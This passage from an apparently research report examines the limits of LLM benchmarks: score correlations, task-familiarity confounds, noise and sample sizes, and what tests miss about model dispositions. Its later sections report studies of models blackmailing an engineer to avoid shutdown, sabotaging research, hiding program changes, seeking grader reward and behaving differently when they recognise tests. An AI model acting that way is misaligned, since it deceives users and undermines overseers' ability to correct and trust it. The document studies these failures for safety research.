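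The pattern may hold better when the tests are very similar. Wang and Heckel (2026) found in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* that models rank in nearly the same order on GSM8K and an altered version of it, but in a very different order on MathQA, another mathematics test. Similar rankings are weaker evidence than a linear relationship between scores, and none of these studies fitted a line to scores from current post-trained models.

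### Why scores on different skills rise together

Models that are good at mathematics also tend to be good at science questions. Principal component analysis measures how much of the variation in a score table such patterns account for. Each row of the table is a model and each column a benchmark, usually rescaled so that every column has the same spread. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. The second is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

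When the scores on two benchmarks have a positive correlation $r$, the first component is proportional to the sum of the rescaled scores and accounts for $(1+r)/2$ of the total variance. If $r$ is 0.8, that is 90%.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found that the first component of the scores accounted for 70% of their variance. Scale is probably the main reason, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and a larger model trained with more computation usually does better on everything.

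A large first component is therefore not evidence that training in one skill improves another. Among schoolchildren of different ages, height correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. If a safety test correlates with the first component, a better safety score may reflect general ability. The 24 benchmarks included no tests of coding or instruction-following, so they can't show how closely those skills correlate with the others.

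#### How an average hides a trade-off

Suppose post-training raises a model's mathematics score by one standard deviation and lowers its instruction-following score by the same amount. The sum of the two rescaled scores stays the same, so the first component does too. The whole change appears in the second component, which is proportional to the difference between them.

Plain averages have the same weakness. After Huan and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with SFT, its IFEval score fell by 27 points, yet the average of its AIME 2024 and IFEval scores rose from 41.1 to 47.2. In the table of 61 models, the second component accounted for only 13% of the variance, but it could still be important because it could include trade-offs like this one.

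### Models that have practised the task

A model can also score well because its developer trained it on the kind of task in the test, even if it never saw a test question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). Examples include adding question-and-answer data to a base model's training and choosing web data by its effect on benchmark scores. They consider the practice legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

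They tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K and fitted this equation to the accuracies, $A$:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$C$ is the computation used to train the model, $c_e$ is the point at which scores start to rise above chance, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report such practices, and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ therefore measures how far newer models outscore older ones trained with the same amount of computation, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

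The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests. Rankings also changed, by an average of 7.7 places on GSM8K and by as many as 21.

#### Knowledge or multiple-choice technique

In a further experiment, newer models' lead on MMLU depended on the question format. MMLU normally lists four options and asks for a letter. When the researchers left out the options and checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, newer models had no significant lead. ARC and HellaSwag are usually scored without listing the options, and newer models led on them only after the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's format. Leaked MMLU questions could not explain a lead on those two tests, so newer models had probably become better at answering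 multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model both mathematics and a format, so the older models may have caught up by learning mathematics. In that case, the newer models' lead reflected a real ability acquired from similar data.

The correction also worked less well on harder tests. It reduced the newer models' lead by only 19% on MMLU-Pro and 33% on the hardest problems in MATH. One likely reason is that most of the practice questions had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining lead fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant. They found the same general pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, though the newer models' initial lead was smaller.

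### Giving every model the same practice

Zhang and colleagues extended this correction to their 24 benchmarks by fine-tuning each of the 61 models on each benchmark's own training data. They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely two benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 before fine-tuning to 0.76 after it, which means that the share of pairs on which two benchmarks agreed rose from about 76% to 88%. The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

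Much of the apparent specialisation of these models therefore came from unequal training. The increase may be slightly overstated, because the researchers excluded six benchmarks over problems during fine-tuning, such as more than a fifth of models failing to improve.

Many tests come without training data, and results can depend heavily on which substitute a researcher uses. Wang and Heckel found that the choice of SFT data changed one model's MATH-500 score by more than 16 points. They instead let each model practise on the test questions without the answers, in two stages:

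1. The model trains with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer, mainly to learn the format.
2. It then answers the remaining questions many times, and earns a reward whenever its answer matches its own most common answer to that question.

In published scores, models that other teams had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model was trained on the benchmark task, this lead almost vanished. Models trained on half of MATH-500 scored nearly the same on the other half as on the half they were trained on, so they had not just fitted individual questions.

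Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. They show that a short practice run without an answer key can produce much of the gain from longer training. However, this practice is itself reinforcement learning on mathematics, so the resulting model is no longer a base model. The earlier evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had seen MATH-500 is another reason for caution, although some Llama models showed a similar pattern. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept an advantage even after equal practice.

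Testing models after equal practice measures what they could do with preparation, which suits a developer who plans to fine-tune one. Someone who wants to know how a finished model handles an unfamiliar request needs the score from before practice, because practice makes the task familiar. The two scores are most useful together, because the score after practice serves as the control for difficulty described earlier.

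Equal practice might also improve developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* treats benchmarking as a game between developers and proves that current leaderboards have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer gains by changing strategy alone. Under mild conditions, tuning every model before the test creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by underlying quality. But outsiders can rarely fine-tune the leading commercial models in the way this would require.

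### Whether post-training mainly fits models to benchmarks

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, June 2026) argues more broadly that post-training works mostly by bringing the benchmark into the training distribution. On this view, when models do badly on a new benchmark, developers collect or generate similar problems and train on them until scores rise, and a capability that nobody has prepared for needs another round of training.

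Their experiment removed pretraining. They gave models with the structure of Qwen2.5 random starting weights, then trained them with SFT on solved problems in mathematics or code, for about 100 billion tokens. If post-training only brought out abilities from pretraining, these models should have failed. These are the results at 14 billion parameters:

| Training | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench V5 |
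|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only, lenient marking | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| SFT only | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Brief pretraining (under 0.1% of the usual data), then SFT | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pretraining, then SFT | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The SFT-only models did far better than the pretrained models without SFT. A model trained only on solved programming problems passed half of a demanding coding test, so a high score on such a test is weak evidence of broad ability.

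#### The case against this argument

The strongest reply is that SFT can teach these skills from scratch but still work differently in a pretrained model. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which both had extensive pretraining. The models that had no pretraining may have learned much of what it normally supplies from a hundred billion tokens of that reasoning.

Other evidence suggests that pretraining still matters a great deal after post-training. Zhang and colleagues measured how well base models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of them could have trained on. The resulting ranking agreed well with the models' benchmark ranking after equal task practice (τ = 0.78). The agreement should have been much weaker if task practice determined the results. However, the models were fine-tuned on far fewer than 100 billion tokens, and heavier training might weaken the connection.

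Fitting a distribution can also involve real generalisation. The SFT-only model solved 25.3% of the problems from a competition held in November 2025, months after the release of its training data. It had learned a method that it could apply to new problems of this kind. Brief pretraining on general web text then closed 84% of the remaining gap in competition mathematics, although nobody had chosen that text to resemble the tests. Hassid and colleagues attribute this gain to better starting weights and basic language skills.

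They also report that models trained on code scored almost zero on mathematics, and models trained on mathematics scored almost zero on code, even with full pretraining. These low scores may mostly reflect the marking method. The pretrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 4.2% on MATH-500 when the marking program required an answer in a box, and 61.8% when it accepted other formats. After SFT on code, the same model scored 0.1% with the box required, but the researchers don't report its score with other formats accepted. It may have answered mathematics questions with programs.

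The experiment covers only mathematics and code and leaves out reinforcement learning, which Hassid and colleagues say needs a pretrained model that sometimes finds correct answers. They also acknowledge that developers usually train on many domains together. The argument is therefore more convincing about what benchmark scores can prove than about how post-training works in general.

### How much scores vary by chance

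Small differences in a score table may be noise. The same model can give different answers when a researcher repeats a test, and training it again with another random seed produces a slightly different model. A test also includes only a sample of the questions it could have contained.

Lambert gives standard deviations for tests used on Olmo 3, calculated by running each of 14 models three times without retraining. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) ran HumanEval's 164 problems repeatedly on two models, and *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) trained a small Gemma model with three seeds.

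| What varies | Test | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers | GPQA | 1.5 |
| The model's answers | ZebraLogic | 0.6 |
| The model's answers | LiveCodeBench, average of ten runs | 0.3 |
| The model's answers | HumanEval, Gemini and Qwen-Coder | 1.1 and 2.0 |
| The training seed | GPQA Diamond | 1.0 |
| The training seed | MMLU | 0.1 |
| The choice of questions | GPQA Diamond, 198 questions, score near 50% | 3.6 |

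The LiveCodeBench figure looks stable because it is already an average of ten runs. If those runs were independent, a single run would have a standard deviation of about 0.9.

The last row comes from the usual formula, $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, for a score $p$ on $n$ questions. For GPQA, it is more than twice the run-to-run figure. If a developer repeats a test several times and gets nearly the same score, the model is consistent on those questions, but its score on another 198 questions of the same kind could still differ by several points.

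#### Signal and noise

Olmo 3's developers judged tests by whether scores differed more between models than between saved versions of one model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, express this comparison as a ratio:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\max_{j,k} |m_j - m_k| \,/\, \bar{m}}{\text{sd}(\text{last } n \text{ checkpoints}) \,/\, \bar{c}}$$

The numerator is the signal, which is the largest difference between any two models' scores $m_j$ and $m_k$, divided by the average score $\bar{m}$. The denominator is the noise, which is the standard deviation of scores across the last few versions of one model saved during training, divided by their average score $\bar{c}$.

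The researchers tested whether a benchmark's signal-to-noise ratio predicts how well it guides decisions. For example, a developer might train small models on two datasets, then use the better dataset for a large model. Using 25 datasets, the researchers counted how often pairs of datasets ranked in the same order for small models as for models with a billion parameters. Across benchmarks, this agreement had a correlation of 0.79 with the signal-to-noise ratio, while signal or noise alone predicted it poorly.

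More questions did not always help, as the 16 MMLU subjects with the best ratios led to better decisions than all 57. Of 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, half were among the 20 with the worst ratios. Averaging scores over a model's last few saved versions raised agreement from 68.9% to 71.3% for the average of all 30 tasks.

These results concern base models, and post-training may produce different kinds of noise. A high ratio also does not make a benchmark a good test of generalisation. If some developers have trained on a test's questions and others haven't, their models' scores will be far apart and stable, so the ratio will be high even though the gap comes from exposure to the questions.

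#### How many questions a comparison needs

Comparing two generalisation gaps requires four scores, either from two models or from one model before and after training. If the scores are independent, the standard error of the difference between the gaps is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n_i}}$$

For example, the earlier comparison started GRPO and further DPO from the same Tülu 3 model. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores was 59.1 points for GRPO and 50.4 for DPO, a difference of 8.7. IFEval has 541 prompts and IFBench has 300, so if each prompt is treated as passed or failed, the standard error of that difference is 4.3 points. The difference is about two standard errors, so even a difference this large is only borderline evidence that the methods differ.

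When every score is near 50% and both tests have $n$ questions, the formula simplifies to $1/\sqrt{n}$. By the usual standard, a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. This requires the true difference to be about 2.8 standard errors. To detect a five-point change in a gap, each test therefore needs

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8}{0.05}\right)^2 \approx 3{,}100 \text{ questions}$$

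The researcher needs fewer questions if they compare results question by question, since a question that was easy before training is usually easy afterwards. If the results before and after training have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, the number needed halves to about 1,600.

| Questions in each test | Smallest detectable change, independent scores | Smallest detectable change, matched questions (correlation 0.5) |
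|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 points | 14 points |
| 500 | 13 points | 9 points |
| 1,500 | 7 points | 5 points |
| 3,100 | 5 points | 4 points |

Many of the tests in this report, including MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench V5 (327 problems), are much too small for this purpose. Scores near 0% or 100% vary less, so measuring them takes fewer questions, but they leave little room to see a change.

Asking each question several times helps if training makes most questions slightly easier, because the repeated answers reveal small changes in the chance of success. It helps much less if training makes some questions easier and others harder, since the result then depends on which questions the test includes.

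Comparing training methods also requires training several models with each method, using different seeds. If changing the seed shifts each of the four scores independently, with a standard deviation of about one point, the difference between the two methods' gaps has a standard deviation of about 2 points, however many questions the tests contain. Averaging the scores of three models per method would reduce this to about 1.2 points.

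## What skill tests leave unknown about a model's aims and conduct

Even if researchers used enough questions and training runs to measure a model's skills very precisely, they would know only how it responds to prompts like those in their tests. Developers also need to know how the model will act when nobody is grading it, when a rule blocks the easiest way to finish a task, or when a user asks for something harmful.

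### How different dispositions earn the same score

A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. The term describes only behaviour, not what happens inside the model. Three hypothetical models could all answer the pen problem correctly but behave differently if the answer key is wrong and they can see it, or if the question comes from a real customer.

| | Ordinary test | Test with a visible, wrong key (£6) | Real customer, no marking |
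|---|---|---|---|
| Model A gives the correct answer | £8 | £8 | £8 |
| Model B gives the answer the marking program will accept | £8 | £6 | Unpredictable |
| Model C works carefully only when the prompt looks like a test | £8 | £8 | A careless guess |

The ordinary test cannot distinguish these models, and adding more price problems or improving the marking program would not help. Two models that give the same responses to every prompt in a test will get the same score, however the responses are marked. To tell them apart, a researcher has to think of a prompt on which they would behave differently.

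Evidence that a skill carries over to new problems has the same limitation. Suppose RLVR raises scores on familiar and held-out price problems equally, so the carried-over gain is 1. Training could still have produced any of the three dispositions, because a model with any of them would solve the held-out problems too.

*Fitness-Seekers*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this reasoning to reinforcement learning. A model that pursued reward for its own sake would do well in training, but so would models with a range of related motivations. Redwood considers it far from certain that any of these motivations will arise, partly because some training techniques let a model with the intended motivations earn nearly as much reward.

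#### What broad testing can rule out

The main reply to this argument is that tests can be broad and varied. Passing each new kind of prompt rules out the dispositions that would fail on it. One prompt that shows a wrong answer key is enough to expose Model B. In the earlier safety experiments, the models trained with PPO and ORPO accepted harmful requests at similar rates on the familiar test but differed by about 50 points on one additional test.

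If a model does well on tests across many subjects, formats and settings, only two kinds of disposition could explain the results. Either the model works well almost everywhere, or its behaviour depends, like Model C's, on something that distinguishes all the tests from ordinary use. The second explanation seems far-fetched for a model that can't recognise a test. It is more plausible for the most capable models, which can often tell tests from real use, so broad testing gives less assurance about these models, even though the stakes are highest for them.

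### A model built to fail outside its training

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built models that succeed in training and fail elsewhere. They start from the idea that a language model can behave like a mixture of policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}$$

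Here $\pi_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $i$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the model follows policy $i$, and the numbers $\eta_i$ set the weights.

In this simplified model, reinforcement learning changes the weights but leaves the policies alone. Let $r_i$ be policy $i$'s average reward on the training prompts, and $\bar{R} = \sum_i w_i r_i$ the average reward of the whole mixture. Adjusting each $\eta_i$ in the direction that raises $\bar{R}$ gives

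$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

A policy's $\eta_i$ therefore rises when its reward is above average and falls when it is below. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, if training continues long enough, the weight of every policy with less than the highest reward falls to zero. They also prove that if several policies tie for the highest reward, the ones that started with more weight grow faster, so their lead over the others keeps increasing.

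The equation doesn't cover prompts outside training, so a policy could behave very well or very badly on them without changing $r_i$. When two policies earn the same reward, which one training produces depends on the starting weights, which come from earlier training.

#### The same questions under two labels

The researchers tested this idea on Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small model from Google, with multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before each question and defined two policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, while "Bob" does the reverse. Each response began with the policy's name, so the researchers could see which policy the model followed.

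The experiment began with SFT on 1,500 examples, made by pairing each of 375 questions with every combination of label and policy. Afterwards the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half. The next stage was reinforcement learning on 480 prompts, all with label A, which rewarded only correct answers.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of answering as Alice | about 0.5 | about 1 |
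| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0.00 |

These are averages over five random seeds. The drop to zero wasn't caused by harder questions, because the questions were identical under both labels. It wasn't caused by lost knowledge either, because the model answered the same questions under label A about as well as the original Gemma, which scored 0.65. The carried-over gain was −0.40/0.23, or about −1.7. Training on label B instead raised accuracy under label B and lowered it to zero under label A.

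The collapse also occurred with three other models, one of them with 27 billion parameters, and when the researchers replaced the two artificial labels with two different question sets. In another version, the policies had no names, but one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese. Training on either label again made the model do much worse on the other, though it still occasionally answered correctly.

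#### Twenty policies and a broader training set

A larger experiment is relevant to the reply about broad testing. It used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered under a different set of three labels and refused under the other three. After reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F, accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and fell to zero under B, C and E.

Training on more labels narrowed the set of possible policies. Ten of the twenty policies answer under label A, four answer under both A and D, and only one answers under A, D and F. That policy still refuses under the other three labels, because the researchers included no policy that answered under all six. Such a policy would have earned the same reward on A, D and F, and training would have favoured whichever of the two started with more weight.

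In another experiment, the labels were years. Three policies answered questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. The starting model mostly followed the 2024 policy. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions moved it mainly to the 2025 policy, and further training on 2026 questions moved it to the 2026 policy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero. A developer who updated such a model every year on recent tasks would fix each year's failures and face the same problem the next year.

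#### Why the result says nothing about frequency

These experiments show that training can improve a model on one set of prompts and ruin its performance on another that needs exactly the same skill. They don't show how often this happens, because Barzdukas and colleagues created the failures themselves by writing the policies, teaching them to the model and choosing labels that made the two kinds of prompt easy to tell apart. In the experiment with years, no policy answered 2027 questions, so the model could not succeed on them without learning something new.

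To estimate the frequency, a researcher would need to know how much weight ordinary models give to such policies before reinforcement learning. Real training can also change the policies themselves, which the equation leaves out. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their setting as deliberately artificial. They found it hard to make the labels, tasks and policies more natural at the same time.

Other researchers look for general patterns in how goals carry over to new settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on more than 100 sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that the features that stood out most drove how the agents generalised.

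### Graders that learned a correlated feature

In an older study, *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) found similar ambiguity without deliberately introducing it. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses follows an instruction better. They used 69 pairs of training and test sets, mostly with LLaMA-30B, a base model from early 2023.

They measured generalisation with a control for difficulty. If $S$ is the grader's accuracy on an unfamiliar test and $T$ is the accuracy the same base model reaches when trained on that kind of test, then

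$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{S}{T}$$

A grader trained only on Python problems reached 87% elicitation on questions about American history. Another, trained on normal Python, reached 96% on a version of Python with altered syntax. These results may suggest that the graders had learned what it means to follow an instruction, but they do not establish it.

Clymer and colleagues then wrote tests in which following the instruction conflicted with other features of a typical good response. One kind offered a reward for disobedience. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using capitals, but the prompt adds that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Graders trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. They also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones, and reproduced common human misconceptions.

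The base model's probabilities, taken before any training as a grader, predicted the graders' choices better than the correct answers did. LLaMA-30B's graders chose the more probable response on 70% of test items but the correct one on only 66%. In ordinary training data, the response that follows the instruction is usually also the more probable one, so a grader could score well by learning either feature. Further analysis cast doubt on whether the graders relied on probability itself. They may have learned features common in web text, such as an agreeable tone.

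High accuracy on familiar judgements was also a poor guide to which training method generalised best. The researchers selected 15 difficult shifts and measured each method's improvement over the simple rule, as a percentage of what the model was capable of. Standard fine-tuning averaged 94% accuracy when tested on the kind of judgement it was trained on, but improved on the rule by only 4% on the difficult shifts. A method that reads the judgement from the model's internal activity averaged 86% on familiar judgements and improved on the rule by 12%. Both methods fell far short of the maximum possible improvement of about 48%.

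Larger models generalised better on the ordinary shifts but not on the ones designed to expose mistakes. The models are now old, and the largest had only 30 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about current graders. But they show that a grader can pass varied tests for the wrong reason, even with a control for difficulty. Clymer and colleagues also point out that a language model trained with a flawed grader may learn to exploit the flaw.

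### Whether safety training reaches new situations

Assistants can also behave well in familiar settings and badly in new ones. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reported tests of models acting as autonomous agents in fictional scenarios that left them no ethical way to achieve their goals. Some models chose harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic concluded that current safety training did not reliably prevent this.

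*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) later traced Claude 4's behaviour in these scenarios mainly to a gap in its training. Almost all of its safety data was ordinary chat without software tools. This had been enough when people mostly used models for conversation, but the training's effects did not reliably carry over to agents. A developer who tested only chat would have missed the failure.

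#### Training close to the test

The researchers compared several ways to close the gap, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4. Their main tests were "honeypots", scenarios that give a model an unethical way to reach its goal. The table gives the average rate of misconduct in three of these, which offered opportunities for blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training data | Amount, in tokens | Misconduct |
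|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the assistant resists temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training a model on ten thousand examples of the right action, in scenarios much like the test, barely improved its behaviour. Adding good reasons to the responses made a large difference. But Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misconduct on held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of behaviour.

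The released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. In situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on such scenarios. Training on a safety test can therefore hide a problem from developers without fixing it. The test becomes a development benchmark, as IFEval does for instruction-following when models are trained on its constraints.

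#### Data unlike the test

The advice data worked at least as well with far less text, and the model trained on it also did best on a broader audit. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, which is very different from the model having to act itself. Chat data with the right content can evidently improve an agent's conduct.

The quality of the responses used in training mattered a great deal. Claude first rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, misconduct rose to 19%. They believe that teaching a model the reasons for good conduct works better than only demonstrating it. The results support this, but the rewriting may also have improved the responses in other ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons.

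Training that was less direct also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In another, the researchers added descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat exercises for reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful for the task, but conduct in the honeypots improved slightly faster.

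Anthropic did all of this work on its own models, mostly with its own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say that a score of 0% on these tests doesn't guarantee safety, and that they can't rule out scenarios in which Claude would still take harmful actions.

### How narrow training changes conduct elsewhere

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of misbehaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations.

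In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to give false or unsafe medical advice. Its scores fell by 0.30 to 0.35 on two health tests, as expected, but also by 0.36 on a general test of misalignment and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions, on scales from 0 to 1.

The researchers then tested whether good conduct generalises in the same way. They replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. They trained a baseline model on only the standard mixture, with the same amount of computation. The new model scored higher than the baseline on 44 of 53 separately developed tests of conduct, with an average gain of 9.1 points across all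 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the gains and three of the declines were statistically significant.

A stricter version used only health conversations for the 5%. The model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One of these measures whether a model avoids cheating on coding tasks it cannot solve honestly, and the score rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Rewarding general helpfulness on the 5% data instead did not reproduce the gains from the original mixture.

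This is strong evidence that broad tests can reveal something general about a model. Health conversations are very different from impossible coding tasks, so habits specific to medicine would be unlikely to help with both. But it does not fully answer the argument from identical scores. The training rewarded responses that met written criteria for good conduct, so a model that had become better at recognising what such criteria call for could also improve on many of the tests.

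The trained model also resisted harmful fine-tuning. After the same medical training, it lost only 0.08 on the misalignment test and 0.07 on the alignment questions. But Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance could come from reinforcement learning in general, because the comparison model had received none.

### Whether safety scores measure more than capability

A better safety score may reflect only greater general ability. Critics call it "safetywashing" when developers present such a gain as progress in safety.

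Jagadeesh and colleagues compared scores on a large set of alignment tests across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was only 0.107. The first principal component accounted for 28% of the variance, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance. They interpret this as a sign of some shared tendency behind the scores.

These figures are evidence against the idea that all the tests measure general capability, because such tests should correlate strongly. In the earlier table of 61 models and 24 mostly skill-based benchmarks, the first component accounted for 70% of the variance. The comparison is rough, because those models varied widely in size, which strengthens correlations, while the OpenAI models were all fairly capable. Noisy tests would also correlate weakly, even if they all measured general capability.

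Individual tests can correlate closely with capability even when the average correlation is low. OpenAI's own test of beneficial traits might be one of them. Its scores rose steadily from o3 to GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 as the models became more capable. They also had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on an internal test of factual accuracy, where greater knowledge would presumably help.

The training experiments are better evidence than these correlations. In the health-only comparison, the two models started from the same point, used the same amount of computation, and shared 95% of their training data. A difference in general capability is therefore unlikely to explain the 26-point improvement in not cheating.

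### Training that favours pleasing the grader

Model B, which gave whatever answer the marking program would accept, is an example of reward-seeking. Reinforcement learning could encourage this tendency because working out what a grader will accept is a reliable way to earn reward on almost any task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for reward-seeking, which ordinary benchmarks do not. The researchers took four versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach each version that its grader wanted one thing while another authority, such as its users or developers, wanted something else. They then observed which preference the model followed. This conflict makes it possible to distinguish models that would otherwise score the same. Later versions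 of o3 followed the grader's preference more often, which suggests that the training had strengthened reward-seeking.

The effect may not occur in every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, whose developers have released versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. This was a project for a short course. Both results can be right, since o3's training probably differed from Olmo's in many ways.

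#### When more varied training might make it worse

Varied training data usually helps a model generalise, but it may also favour reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* explains why with a simple mathematical model. Suppose training is split equally among 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets practice in 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader will reward gets practice in all of it. If the developer switches to 1,000 kinds of task without training for longer, each specialised trick gets a tenth as much practice, but the general habit gets the same amount. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is diverse enough.

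*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It is meant to measure the training pressures behind these changes so that researchers can test arguments like this one, most of which have so far been qualitative.

Other habits besides reward-seeking are useful across many kinds of task. A reader of *Physics of RL* objected that arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of doing what the user intended, which earns as much reward as pleasing the grader when the grader is accurate, but less when the grader makes mistakes. Training on a wider variety of tasks may therefore be harmful mainly when it adds tasks with flawed graders.

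This would fit the Anthropic results, in which more varied data improved conduct. That data came with responses or rewards chosen to encourage the intended behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their methods might not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

### Observed conduct and awareness of tests

Researchers also look for misconduct directly by simulating real work. Anthropic has described simulated deployments in which frontier models altered records, hid a change to a program, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person acting on their behalf. Because the researchers were searching for such behaviour, these cases show that it can happen but not how often it would in ordinary use.

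A benchmark that marks only the finished product would give full marks to a model that hid a change to a program from the user, as long as the program passed its tests. To count this as a failure, the benchmark would also have to record what the model told the user about its work.

Misconduct is harder to find if a model knows that it is being tested. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that frontier models can tell artificial tests from real use, and reports of models reasoning about which behaviour would score best. This ability does not prove that a model behaves differently in real use, but it removes a reason for confidence in the results, because a model like the invented Model C needs it to pass every test and then behave differently elsewhere. Longer or more varied tests don't solve the problem if the model recognises them all. More realistic tests and records of what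 models do in actual use would help.

Records of model misconduct include only what somebody has noticed. In 2025, Anthropic knew of no real deployment in which a model had acted as models did in its blackmail scenarios, but subtler behaviour, such as a hidden change to a program, could easily go unreported.
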